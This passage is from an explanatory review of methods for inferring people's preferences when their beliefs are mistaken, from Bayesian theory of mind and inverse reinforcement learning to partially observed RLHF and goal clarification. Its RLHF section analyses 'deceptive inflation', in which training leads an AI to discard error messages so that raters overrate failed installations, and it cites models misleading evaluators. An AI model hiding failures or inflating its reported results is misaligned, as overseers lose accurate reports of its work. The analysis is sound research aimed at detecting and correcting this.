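The results are in some respects weaker than the correlations suggest. The cue-based model predicted belief judgements in the first experiment about as well as the Bayesian one, although Baker and colleagues had to fit ten weights for it, and another 48 for the second experiment. The 73 animations fell into seven basic types, and within a type the Bayesian model's predictions about liking had almost no correlation with people's ratings. Baker and colleagues had also dropped five animations in which the student's path made no sense for a rational person, but an assistant in daily use could not leave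 such cases out.

The student was a triangle on a screen with no real tastes, so people's judgements of its tastes could not be right or wrong. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may expect others to be more rational than they really are. If so, a model that closely matches human judgements could also share their errors.

Bayesian theory of mind has since become a standard reference point for researchers who infer preferences. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this research with showing how to model beliefs separately from the state of the world. It contrasts the approach with ToMnet, a 2018 neural network that handles larger problems but does not produce an explicit reward function.

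### Beliefs about how actions work

The walkers and the student know what each step will do and are wrong only about what they will find. Reddy and colleagues instead model a person who is wrong about the transition probabilities. They call the probabilities the person believes "internal dynamics", written here as T̂(s′ | s, a).

Nobody can observe T̂ directly. A recording shows what the person did and what happened next, but not what they expected to happen. Reddy and colleagues therefore first observe the person on tasks where the goal is already known, so that the person's actions show how they think the world works.

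The commuter from the previous section believes that the train is punctual on 95% of days, when the true figure is 60%, and correctly believes that the bus is punctual on 90%. Suppose that β is 10 and that the commuter's employer runs a competition in which only arriving on time counts, with a value of 1. Someone who knew the true figures would take the train on 5% of days, but the commuter takes it on 62%. Applying the softmax rule in reverse to the commuter's choices gives a difference in believed punctuality of 0.05 in the train's favour.

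After the competition, the commuter takes the train on 82% of days. An observer who uses the real timetable would conclude that the commuter prefers trains to buses by 0.45, while one who uses the belief from the competition would conclude that the preference is only 0.10.

This works only if the competition removed every other motive. If the commuter still enjoyed trains during the competition, they would have taken the train on 82% of days then too. The observer would attribute the whole effect to belief and later conclude that the commuter had no liking for trains.

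The full method, inverse soft Q-learning, applies the same idea to long sequences of actions:

1. The developer chooses several training tasks with known reward functions Rᵢ and records what the person does in each.
2. The developer chooses a family of possible internal dynamics T̂. The tasks all share one T̂, but each has its own value function Qᵢ.
3. An algorithm adjusts T̂ and the Qᵢ together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, with P(a | s) ∝ exp(Qᵢ(s, a)).
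4. The algorithm adds a penalty wherever Qᵢ differs from the values that a person who believed T̂ would calculate:

Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) · [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ · Vᵢ(s′)]

5. The developer uses the fitted T̂ in place of the true probabilities when inferring rewards on new tasks.

The central assumption is that people act almost optimally given their internal dynamics. The method also requires knowledge of the real dynamics, at least when the AI is to help with the task.

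One training task is not enough to infer what a person believes. If the person only tries to reach a single target, a belief that every button leads straight to that target explains anything they do. A second target rules that belief out, because the same button cannot lead straight to both. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T̂ to outcomes that some real action could produce, so that the person's mistake amounts to pressing the wrong button. This helped when a simulated user had the buttons mixed up in the same way everywhere, but gave inconsistent results when the mix-up varied from place to place.

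In one simulation, the user tried to steer a moving point but believed that inertia did not exist, so they kept overshooting. The two-stage method recovered this belief. In another simulation, it inferred the rewards of users who were mistaken about which button did what in a grid world. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed on the same data because it used the real dynamics. A method that estimated rewards and internal dynamics together, without known training tasks, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

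### Twelve players and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on people. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the training tasks. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. By design, the system had no access to the player's target site.

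The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. Their play best fit a belief that the game ran more slowly than it really did. The assistant used this inferred belief to calculate where the player would expect each command to take the spacecraft, then chose the action that would actually come closest to that result.

With assistance, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

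The experiment does not prove that the players held the beliefs the method attributed to them. Assistance cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone with slow reactions, however well they understood gravity. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too demanding. An assistant that explained gravity would help a player who misunderstands it, but not one who understands it but cannot keep up with the game.

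Each participant's assistant used data from earlier participants, and Reddy and colleagues found that fitting a model to the participant's own play produced the same model. The study is therefore evidence of an error that the players shared. It provides less evidence about whether the method can identify a misunderstanding peculiar to one person. Reddy and colleagues tested the assistant with real players, but they inferred reward functions only in simulation.

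### How much error to allow

Known training tasks are often unavailable. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the reward function and the internal dynamics together, and use a prior to keep the two apart. For each recorded step from s to s′, their method maximises

log P(a | s; R, T̂) + λ · log T̂(s′ | s, a)

The first term rewards explanations that make the person's action probable. The second, weighted by λ, rewards internal dynamics that predict what really happened. A very large λ restores the accurate-belief assumption for the situations in the data. At λ = 0, the inferred beliefs can be anything that explains the person's behaviour.

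Wei and colleagues explain why a term of this kind is necessary. A person may repeat an action because its result is valuable or because they are too optimistic about the result, and the method cannot distinguish the two without the second term. In the commuter example, a high λ would lower the commuter's inferred belief about the train's punctuality towards 60% and increase their inferred liking for trains.

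The developer has to choose λ, because the right value cannot be inferred from the recorded actions. Unlike Reddy and colleagues, Wei and colleagues aimed for policies that perform well when data are limited. In their tests on simulated robots, assuming a very accurate expert made the learned policy more robust. That assumption is reasonable for a skilled demonstrator, but a developer who expects people to be mistaken would need a lower λ.

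### Beliefs distorted by fading memory

All these methods take the mistaken belief as given. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) try to explain it by considering people who once had the right information but have forgotten some of it, like someone who searches several unlikely places for a mislaid phone.

Let hₜ be the true history of what a person has seen and done up to time t, and h̃ₜ the version they remember. At each step the remembered history changes:

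h̃ₜ ~ f(h̃ₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁; ρ)

The symbol ~ means the new history is drawn at random from the distribution that f gives. The function f adds the latest observation oₜ and action aₜ₋₁, then corrupts some of what is stored. The parameter ρ measures how forgetful the person is.

The person's belief comes from the corrupted history:

b̃ₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | h̃ₜ)

In this model, the person works out their belief afresh from everything they remember, so a lost memory changes what they believe about the past as well as the present. They then use this belief to choose by the softmax rule, so their choices are limited by what they remember. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner could update yesterday's belief with today's observation and then forget the old observations without harm, since the belief already takes them into account.

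Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a T-shaped maze. A simulated person starts in a corridor and sees only nearby squares. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, which the person must remember in order to go to the matching object at one end of the crossbar. At every step, each stored sighting has probability ρ of turning into a default value. When ρ is 0.4, a single sighting survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22.

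The simulated people behaved in recognisable ways:

- At ρ = 0, they stepped down to see the object and went straight to the correct end.
- At 0.4, they stayed longer near the object to collect more sightings.
- At 0.7, they set off, forgot what they had seen and went back to look again.
- At 1, they did not look at all and guessed.

People go back to look when they realise they have forgotten something, so these simulations mainly model ignorance. They do not show how the method would handle someone who confidently remembers the wrong object.

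### Tracking what somebody remembers

An observer who sees the maze and the person's actions has to infer both ρ and the remembered history. The number of possible histories grows too fast for an exact calculation, so Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter. Each particle is a guess, weighted by how well it has explained the person's behaviour so far. The outer particles are guesses at ρ, and each has its own set of inner particles for what a person with that ρ now remembers.

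After each action, the filter does the following:

1. It applies the forgetting function f to every remembered history, using the ρ to which that history belongs.
2. It calculates the belief that each history would produce.
3. It calculates how probable the observed action would be under that belief, and multiplies the weight of the history by the result.
4. It adds up the new weights of the histories under each ρ to update the weight of that ρ, then rescales all the weights.

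For example, suppose an observer thinks ρ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.7, and then sees the person turn back towards the room. If a person with ρ = 0 would do this with probability 0.02 and a person with ρ = 0.7 with probability 0.30, the observer's probability that ρ is 0.7 rises from 0.50 to 0.94.

Zhu and colleagues ran the filter on simulated people with 11 different values of ρ, from 0 to 1. After 100 steps, the average estimate was within 0.0087 of the true value. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and by 95% after 78. Neighbouring values could be hard to tell apart at first. For example, 0.6 also remained plausible for a while when the true ρ was 0.4.

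Zhu and colleagues obtained these results under ideal conditions. The filter was built with correct models of how the simulated people forgot and how the maze worked. The researchers had also calculated the best policy for each possible ρ beforehand. They had no human participants, and they say their account of forgetting is probably too simple for realistic behaviour.

They also built an assistant on top of the filter. It could do nothing, remind the person of an earlier sighting for a small penalty, or recommend a move for a larger one. It learned to do nothing when ρ was 0.3 or less, and to mix reminders and recommendations when ρ was between 0.4 and 0.8. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on recommendations because the person would forget a reminder almost at once.

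This pattern is sensible, but it follows partly from how the simulated person responds to help. They always believe a reminder, but accept a recommended move only when they are unsure what to do. The assistant also knows where the goal is from the start, so it infers what the person remembers, not what they want. A system that infers preferences would also have to treat the reward function as unknown. If the person then walked back down the corridor, they might have forgotten something or changed their mind about the ball.

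### What the developer has to know already

Each method learns about a person's beliefs by taking something else for granted:

| Method | Supplied in advance | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | How actions work, how observations change beliefs, the range of possible beliefs and rewards | Belief, reward function, discounting and noise |
| Baker and colleagues | The map, what is visible from each point, the cost of a step | Initial belief and tastes, or hidden facts if the tastes are known |
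| Reddy and colleagues | Rewards on the training tasks, the real dynamics, the form of the internal dynamics | Internal dynamics, then rewards or intended moves on new tasks |
| Wei and colleagues | Records of what each action led to, the weight λ | Reward function and internal dynamics |
| Zhu and colleagues | The goal, the real dynamics, the form of forgetting | Forgetfulness and current belief |

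The most suitable method depends on which information the developer can get. A company that makes robot arms can ask customers to complete a few set exercises, which provides the known goals that Reddy and colleagues' method needs. The developer of a shopping assistant usually cannot do this, but may have good records of which pages a customer has seen, and can treat those pages as the customer's field of view.

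The list of possible beliefs also has to include the one the person holds. In the noodle example, an observer who considers all four explanations equally likely beforehand assigns a 43% probability to the person being a noodle lover who thinks the shop is open, and 41% to the person avoiding doughnuts. If the developer leaves out the false belief, the probability that the person is avoiding doughnuts rises to 72%. An assistant might then steer a noodle lover away from doughnut shops instead of telling them that the noodle shop has closed.

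## Modelling mistaken beliefs about the AI

A rater may believe that an AI assistant finished a task when it skipped half the steps, and the owner of a household robot may believe that the robot can climb a ladder when it cannot. Researchers have modelled these two mistakes in different ways.

Unlike a false belief about a noodle shop, the rater's mistake can affect what the AI learns. The AI is trained on the rater's feedback, so it can learn to produce whatever the rater mistakes for good work.

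### What the rater sees

Lang and colleagues model an AI that sees the full state of its environment and a rater who sees only part of it, such as a log file. Each complete sequence of states, x, produces a sequence of observations, o. The belief B(x | o) is the probability the rater assigns to x after seeing o. These probabilities form the belief matrix B, which has a row for each possible o and a column for each possible x.

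The rater judges what they saw by its expected return:

(B·G)(o) = Σ B(x | o) · G(x)

In the comparison formula, expected returns replace the actual ones:

P(o ≻ o′) = σ(β · [(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])

If raters see everything and believe what they see, this becomes the standard RLHF formula. Each row of B only has to add up to 1, so B can describe a careless rater as well as a careful one.

In the paper's main example, an AI installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. The rater sees only the log, which always shows successful installations. It also shows an error message when an installation fails, unless the AI has added an instruction that discards errors. If the log shows only the drivers, the AI may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the failure.

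Installing the drivers is worth 1, installing CUDA is worth another 10, and a failed attempt costs 5. Hiding the failure costs a further 1. Suppose that the rater considers both explanations of an ambiguous log equally likely. Leaving out the cases in which the AI never installs the drivers, B looks like this, with the return of each sequence in the column headings:

| Log | Stopped after drivers (1) | Hidden failure (−5) | Visible failure (−4) | Success, errors logged (11) | Success, errors discarded (11) | Expected return |
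|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Drivers, CUDA error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Drivers, CUDA installed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11 |

The rater values both a hidden failure, which is really worth −5, and stopping after the drivers, which is really worth 1, at −2.

### What ordinary RLHF learns from this rater

A developer who uses standard RLHF treats the rater's comparisons as comparisons of what really happened. If each sequence of states always produces the same observations, the developer will infer the following return function, up to an additive constant:

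G_obs(x) = (B·G)(O(x))

O(x) is what the rater sees when x happens. Training then maximises the average G_obs of the policy π, which Lang and colleagues call J_obs(π), when it should maximise the average true return, J(π). They show that direct preference optimisation, which trains an AI on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time. The AI's three main options compare as follows:

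| Policy | True value J | Value to the rater J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and discard errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that discards errors, although the rater would prefer the one that logs them if they knew what each was doing.

The result depends on how suspicious the rater is. Let p be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers, and let r be the extra penalty for hiding one. To the rater, a visible failure looks worse than stopping by 5, and a hidden failure looks worse by p · (5 + r). RLHF therefore favours discarding errors whenever p is below 5 / (5 + r). With r = 1, it favours logging errors only if p is above about 83%.

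Such a rater's belief may have been reasonable at first. If the AI never discarded errors before training, a low p was accurate, but the same belief becomes false when training changes the AI's behaviour. Lang and colleagues note that J_obs would equal J if the rater knew exactly which policy had produced each log and reasoned perfectly about it, but they call this case unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

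For any sequence, the rater's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Let E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) be the averages of these errors under a policy π. Lang and colleagues use them to define two kinds of bad behaviour, relative to a reference policy such as the truly optimal one:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference policy. It looks better to the rater, and the rater overestimates it more.
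- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower J than the reference policy. The rater underestimates it less, but it achieves less.

In the CUDA example, discarding errors is deceptive inflation because it raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5 and J_obs from 3.5 to 4.5. The definition does not require the AI to intend deception.

Overjustification is less obviously a fault, because the rater ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student spending the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting with their adviser describing last week's work. The student could describe it in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to discuss what to do next. With the longer description, the adviser learns more about the work but has no time to give advice.

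The CUDA example also produces overjustification if the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers. This is worth 1, but the rater suspects a hidden failure and values it at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors logged is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly because the log would show any failure. RLHF therefore selects the attempt, even though it will probably fail.

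Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to fail when observations are deterministic. Take a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J, and compare it with one that is optimal for J but not for J_obs. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem follows from the identity

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so J_obs − J is larger for it. Since J_obs − J equals E⁺ − E⁻, the selected policy must also have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

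The theorem classifies failures but does not measure how common or severe they are. A developer also cannot judge a policy by the rater's errors alone. Lang and colleagues give examples in which RLHF produces an optimal policy that the rater overestimates, and others in which it produces a poor policy that the rater underestimates.

There is some evidence that RLHF has such effects on real people. Lang and Forré cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people who had limited time or skill to check answers and programs. These people overestimated how well the models had done.

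### Building the rater's view into the model

A developer who knows B can put it into the comparison formula when fitting the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters on the CUDA task and on a second task in which the AI installs Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical library.

In the NumPy task, the default log shows only errors, so it is empty whether the AI installs NumPy successfully or skips the installation. The AI can print a long log that proves the installation worked, but the rater dislikes reading it. Skipping is worth 0, a successful installation is worth 5, or 4 with the long log, and a failed one is worth −1. If the rater is 90% sure that an empty log means success, skipping looks worth 4.5 to them, which is more than 4, so RLHF trains the AI to skip. If they are only 10% sure, RLHF trains it to print the long log.

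| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the correct B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install, discard errors | Install, discard errors | Install, log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Install, log errors | Stop after drivers | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% silent success | Skip NumPy | Install, default log | Install, default log |
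| NumPy | 50% | 10% silent success | Install, long log | Install, default log | Install, default log |

Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of the four cases, but modelling the rater's view did in three of them. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the rater's choices did not contain enough information to guarantee it.

These tests gave the learning system the exact choice probabilities of a rater whose beliefs the developer knew perfectly. They show that the method can work when its assumptions hold. Real raters do not calculate expected returns or follow the softmax rule exactly. Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as in the model.

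### What the rater's choices leave open

The correct B did not help in the first CUDA case because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI discards errors. The rater's choices therefore reveal only an average of the values of these two outcomes.

If the rater thinks errors are equally likely to have been logged or discarded in a successful run, the average value of a success is 10. Both kinds of success could be worth 10, but a success could also be worth 9 with errors logged and 11 with errors discarded. At a 50% chance of success, logging errors would then be worth 3 and discarding them 3.5, so an AI that learned these values would discard errors even though its developer had modelled the rater's beliefs correctly.

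Lang and colleagues describe everything that such feedback leaves open. A return function G̃ produces exactly the same choices as the true G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ ∈ ker B ∩ im Γ

- c is a constant, which does not affect the best policy.
- ker B, the kernel of B, contains every change to the returns that averages zero under the rater's belief, whatever the rater sees. Subtracting 1 from one kind of success and adding 1 to the other is such a change.
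- Γ is the function that adds up the rewards of the states in a sequence. Its image, im Γ, contains all the return functions that some reward function could produce.

The ambiguity is the intersection of ker B and im Γ. More data cannot reduce it, because return functions that differ only by an element of this intersection fit the choices equally well. It can change which policy looks best, unlike the ambiguity that remains when raters see everything.

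The NumPy task has no ambiguity, even though skipping NumPy and installing it silently produce the same log. A developer can work out the value of skipping NumPy from other logs. Comparing a failed NumPy installation with and without Python gives the value of Python. Adding this to the value of doing nothing gives the value of installing Python and skipping NumPy. The rater's rating of the shared log is an average of that value and the value of a silent success, so the developer can solve for the value of a silent success.

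This calculation works only because the return is a sum of rewards for separate states. If each sequence could have any return, any two sequences that always look the same would leave an ambiguity.

Knowing B is therefore not always enough. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF would. They suggest looking for learning methods that produce cautious behaviour when several return functions remain possible.

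The developer also has to know what the rater saw. If the observations are deterministic and the developer knows how they arise, the developer can work them out from the sequence of states. If the observations contain random noise, the rater's choices still determine the return function when two conditions hold: the developer can still recover the rater's choice probabilities, and the rater applies Bayes' rule with a prior that gives every possible sequence a nonzero probability.

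### When the assumed belief is slightly wrong

No developer will know B exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero, small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred returns:

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

Here ρ is an upper bound on the size of the error in B, and ‖·‖ measures size. Q depends on how clearly the true B separates possible return functions from one another. The result holds only when ρ is small enough, and it also bounds how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one.

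Q can be large, as the NumPy task shows. Suppose the rater gives silent success a probability of 0.9, so the silent log looks 4.5 better than skipping. A developer who assumes the rater's probability is 0.85 infers that a successful installation is worth 4.5 / 0.85, or about 5.3, instead of 5. If the rater instead gives silent success a probability of 0.1, the log looks only 0.5 better, and a developer who assumes 0.05 infers a value of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. The developer's assumption is off by 0.05 in both cases, but the second error doubles the inferred value.

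The developer should check how sensitive the result is to B before relying on an estimate of B. Feedback on a log gives little information about an explanation that the rater hardly considers.

### Beliefs about features

The belief matrix is impractical for tasks much larger than these examples. A task with 20 steps and 10 possible states at each step has 10²⁰ possible histories, and no rater assigns a probability to each. Lang and Forré instead assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or how scary a story is.

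Their model gives each feature ω two strengths. One, λ(x, ω), is how far the feature is really present in the sequence x. The other, ε(o, ω), is how far the rater believes it is present after seeing o. R(ω) is how much the rater values the feature. The true return and the rater's score are then

G(x) = Σ λ(x, ω) · R(ω)

G_O(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) · R(ω)

The values R(ω) appear in both formulas, so a developer who knows the strengths can use the rater's scores to find R and then calculate the true returns from it. Lang and Forré mostly assume that the rater can give a numerical score, which simplifies the mathematics.

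In one of their examples, a developer wants to write stories for a child called Alice and asks her to score four:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lesson | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Solving the two equations from stories 2 and 4 gives 2 for non-linear plots and −1 for moral lessons. Story 3 then gives 1 for scariness, and story 1 gives −2 for rule-breaking. With these four values, the developer can predict Alice's opinion of any story whose features they can measure.

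In one example of a mistaken belief, a rater scores several programs without noticing that one of them, though valid, has a security vulnerability. If the rater notices no vulnerabilities in the other programs either, none of the scores depends on how the rater values vulnerabilities. A learning system could then fit the scores perfectly with a reward function that favours insecure code.

A second program can solve the problem. Suppose that validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability −5. The rater misses the vulnerability in the first program, which is valid, and gives it a score of 2. They then notice the vulnerability in the second program, which is also valid, and give it −3. The programs have the same features, so their scores are contradictory if the developer assumes that the rater's beliefs are accurate. A developer who knows that the rater missed the first vulnerability can infer both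 values and correct the first program's return to −3.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the rater's scores determine the return of every possible sequence. A model is complete whenever each real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that the rater believes they have seen. The rater can be wrong about many individual cases, as long as their beliefs vary enough and the developer knows those beliefs.

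Prior knowledge about R can make up for missing data. Suppose the developer knows that, for any child, the value of scariness is the negative of the value of moral lessons. The other stories show that moral lessons are worth −1 to Alice, so scariness must be worth +1 and Story 3 is unnecessary.

### Using a model that covers the rater's

The developer usually does not know which features a rater has in mind. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different set of features can replace the true one. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of return function and scores that the other allows. Lang and Forré prove that if the developer's model covers the rater's true model and is complete, any values that fit the rater's scores yield the correct return function.

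Meeting one of the two conditions can make the other harder to meet. Adding features to a model makes it more likely to cover the rater's model, but a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. The developer needs a model general enough to include the rater's way of thinking, and enough data or prior knowledge to determine the extra values.

An example based on the simulated robot hand shows how prior knowledge can help. A hand and a button each occupy one square of a 2 × 2 grid. The hand acts three times and earns a reward of 1 each time it presses while over the button. The evaluator sees each press but, looking from below, cannot tell the top row from the bottom. They consider every sequence of events that fits what they see equally likely.

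The evaluator ignores the scene's orientation and distinguishes only three kinds of press: on the button, next to it and diagonally opposite it. The developer's model is far more detailed, with a separate reward for every combination of state and action. If the developer assumes that rotated or mirrored situations have the same reward, and that only pressing can earn a reward, the developer's model covers the evaluator's and has no ambiguity.

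One view fits only a diagonal press, so the developer can learn the value of such a press from that view's score. A second view could also show a press next to the button, and a third could show one on it, so the developer can work out the other two values in turn. This method fails without the symmetry assumption. If a press in one position beside the button had a reward of 1 and a press in the mirror-image position had a reward of −1, the two would cancel out in every score, so the evaluator's feedback could never rule out these rewards.

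For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose using foundation models, large models trained on broad data, to supply both the real and the believed strengths of features. They draw on research with sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The translation is linear: each interpretable feature is a weighted sum of internal quantities. A linear translation from the developer's features to the rater's would guarantee covering, as long as the same translation works for both what is true and what the rater believes.

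The paper is theoretical, and Lang and Forré offer the proposal as a starting point for experiments. The believed strengths are likely to be the harder part of the proposal, because a foundation model that detects a vulnerability in a program would also have to predict whether a particular rater will miss it.

### What these models of the rater leave out

In the 2024 model, the rater's belief depends only on the observations in front of them, so a rater who catches the AI hiding an error is no more suspicious of the next log. The AI also has no way to speak to the rater, because observations depend on the state of the environment and never directly on what the AI chooses to report. Lang and colleagues leave out of their analysis cases such as an AI that manages somebody's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing.

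This omission probably makes the results too optimistic when applied to a conversational assistant. In the CUDA example, the AI can only leave a silent log, which the human may or may not interpret favourably. An assistant that can write "installation complete" can raise J_obs more directly.

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by giving raters better information instead of modelling their mistakes. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap ratings based on partial views with a few expensive ratings based on full information. They also suggest letting raters question the AI about what it did, which would require extracting the AI's information about the situation and translating it into terms people understand.

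### Goals based on a wrong picture of what the AI can do

A person who gives an instruction has to imagine how the AI will carry it out. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, argue that alignment research has overlooked the mistakes people make when they do this. Their method uses the person's beliefs about the AI to work out what the person meant, without correcting them, whereas in earlier work on explanation the AI tries to correct those beliefs.

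The work covers planning problems in which every action has a predictable result. A state is a list of facts, such as "the tea is made". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. A goal is a set of facts that should be true at the end.

The method distinguishes the following:

- D_R and I_R are the robot's actual abilities and the actual initial state.
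- D_H and I_H are the person's beliefs about those abilities and about the initial state.
- G_H is the goal that the person states.
- G* is the goal that they really have.
- π_H is a plan that they believe the robot could follow.

A stated goal G_H is misaligned if the robot has some plan that achieves G_H but not G*, the goal the person actually wants. By this standard, almost any short request is misaligned, since people leave out what they take for granted.

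In the paper's example, a person asks a robot for a cup of tea. The robot's easiest option is to use poor-quality leaves from the bottom of the cupboard. The person wants good tea and describes a plan in which the robot fetches a ladder, climbs it, takes down the good leaves and makes the tea. The person doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

The plan is useless to the robot as a set of instructions, but it contains information about the goal. The robot can calculate what would happen if the person's beliefs about it were true. At the end, the tea would be made with water and good leaves, the ladder would be next to the cupboard and the robot would have used it. Writing T(π_H, I_H, D_H) for this imagined final state, Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that

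G_H ⊆ G* ⊆ T(π_H, I_H, D_H)

The person therefore wants at least what they asked for and at most what they expected their plan to achieve. The robot has to find out which of the results they expected but didn't ask for matter to them.

### Choosing what to ask

It is no use asking "Is that all you want?", because the person will say yes. They would never think to mention that tea needs water. The robot can instead ask about one fact at a time, for example whether they would mind if it did not use the ladder. Mechergui and Sreedharan give an algorithm that tries to ask as few of these questions as possible:

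1. If the robot cannot achieve the stated goal, it reports that no plan exists.
2. If it can achieve everything in the imagined final state, it does so without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, it ranks the unstated facts by how useful it would be to ask about them, and starts with the most useful.
4. If the person says that a fact matters, the robot adds it to the goal. If the robot cannot achieve the enlarged goal, it reports that no plan exists.
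5. If the person says that a fact does not matter, the robot drops it. If the robot can then achieve everything that remains on the list, it stops asking and carries out the plan.

The ranking uses the effort in the person's plan as evidence. The probability that a fact f belongs to the goal is

P(f ∈ G*) ∝ exp(−β · |C(π_H) − C(π_f)|)

C(π_H) is the number of steps in the person's plan. C(π_f) is the number of steps in the shortest plan that would achieve both the stated goal and f if the person's beliefs were true.

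Suppose the person thinks tea with the nearest leaves takes three steps and tea with the good leaves takes six. Their own plan takes six. With β = 1, the good leaves get a weight of exp(0) = 1. Water gets exp(−3) = 0.05, because three steps would have been enough for tea with water. The extra steps suggest that the person wants the good leaves, just as a walker's detour suggested that the walker wanted noodles. But they are equally good evidence that the person wants the robot to use the ladder, so the robot has to ask.

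A question is also more useful if its answer could show that the goal is out of reach. Asking about the ladder is especially useful for this reason, because using the ladder is the only part of the imagined final state that the robot cannot do. If the person says that the ladder doesn't matter, the robot can get the good leaves another way. If they say that it does, the robot can report that the task is impossible.

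The algorithm always finds a suitable plan if one exists, because in the worst case it asks about every fact. In this example, only the answer about the ladder could change what the robot should do, but over ten runs the algorithm asked 4.2 questions on average and up to 8.

### How well the questions worked

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems from five areas, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. They removed one fact from each goal to create the stated goal. To model the person's beliefs, they randomly deleted some preconditions and some of the effects that make facts false. They compared the number of questions with the number of unstated facts in the imagined final state.

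In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot did not need to ask any questions. It could achieve everything the person expected, so it did not have to find out which parts mattered. In one problem, this spared the person 69 possible questions.

The ranking made less difference. In the other 12 problems, the algorithm asked roughly 63% of the possible questions overall. It skipped few questions in the block-stacking problems (for example, it asked 6.4 of 7 on average) and more in the hardest rover problem (29.3 of 55). Most of the benefit therefore came from simulating the person's plan under their own beliefs. A user would probably lose patience well before answering 29 questions about one task.

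The tests used a simulated person rather than human participants. The algorithm received this person's complete beliefs about the robot, and the simulated person answered every question correctly. A real system would have to estimate D_H and I_H, and a wrong estimate could leave something the person wants out of the imagined final state. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose further work on more realistic models of human decisions and on cases where people's beliefs are less completely known.

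The method for generating beliefs also limits the results. Deleting preconditions makes actions seem easier than they are, and deleting effects hides some of their side effects, so every simulated person overestimated the robot. Real users often underestimate an AI as well. Someone who thinks the robot cannot reach the good leaves might describe a plan that uses the poor ones. The good leaves would then be missing from the imagined final state, so the algorithm would never generate a question about them.

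## Checking whether beliefs and preferences can be told apart

Once a model lets people's beliefs be wrong, many pairs of belief and preference predict the same behaviour. Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs 1 in effort. Ada gives rain a 50% chance and would lose 3 by getting wet. Leo gives it a 10% chance and would lose 15. Without an umbrella, both expect to lose 1.5. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, each takes the umbrella with probability

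P(umbrella) = σ(p · L − 1) = σ(0.5) = 0.62

where p is the believed chance of rain and L is the loss from getting wet. Only the product p · L appears in the formula, so an observer could watch for years without learning which of the two they were watching.

The difference matters when an AI knows more than the person does. Suppose the true chance of rain is 30%. If they knew this, Ada would expect to lose 0.9 without an umbrella and Leo would expect to lose 4.5, so Ada would do better to leave the umbrella at home and Leo should take it.

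### State-dependent utility

Economists knew of this problem long before AI researchers did. They call a person's utility state-dependent if the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which the person receives it. If an observer allows for this, any belief b can be exchanged for another belief b′ that considers the same states possible, with a matching change in the rewards:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) · b(s) / b′(s)

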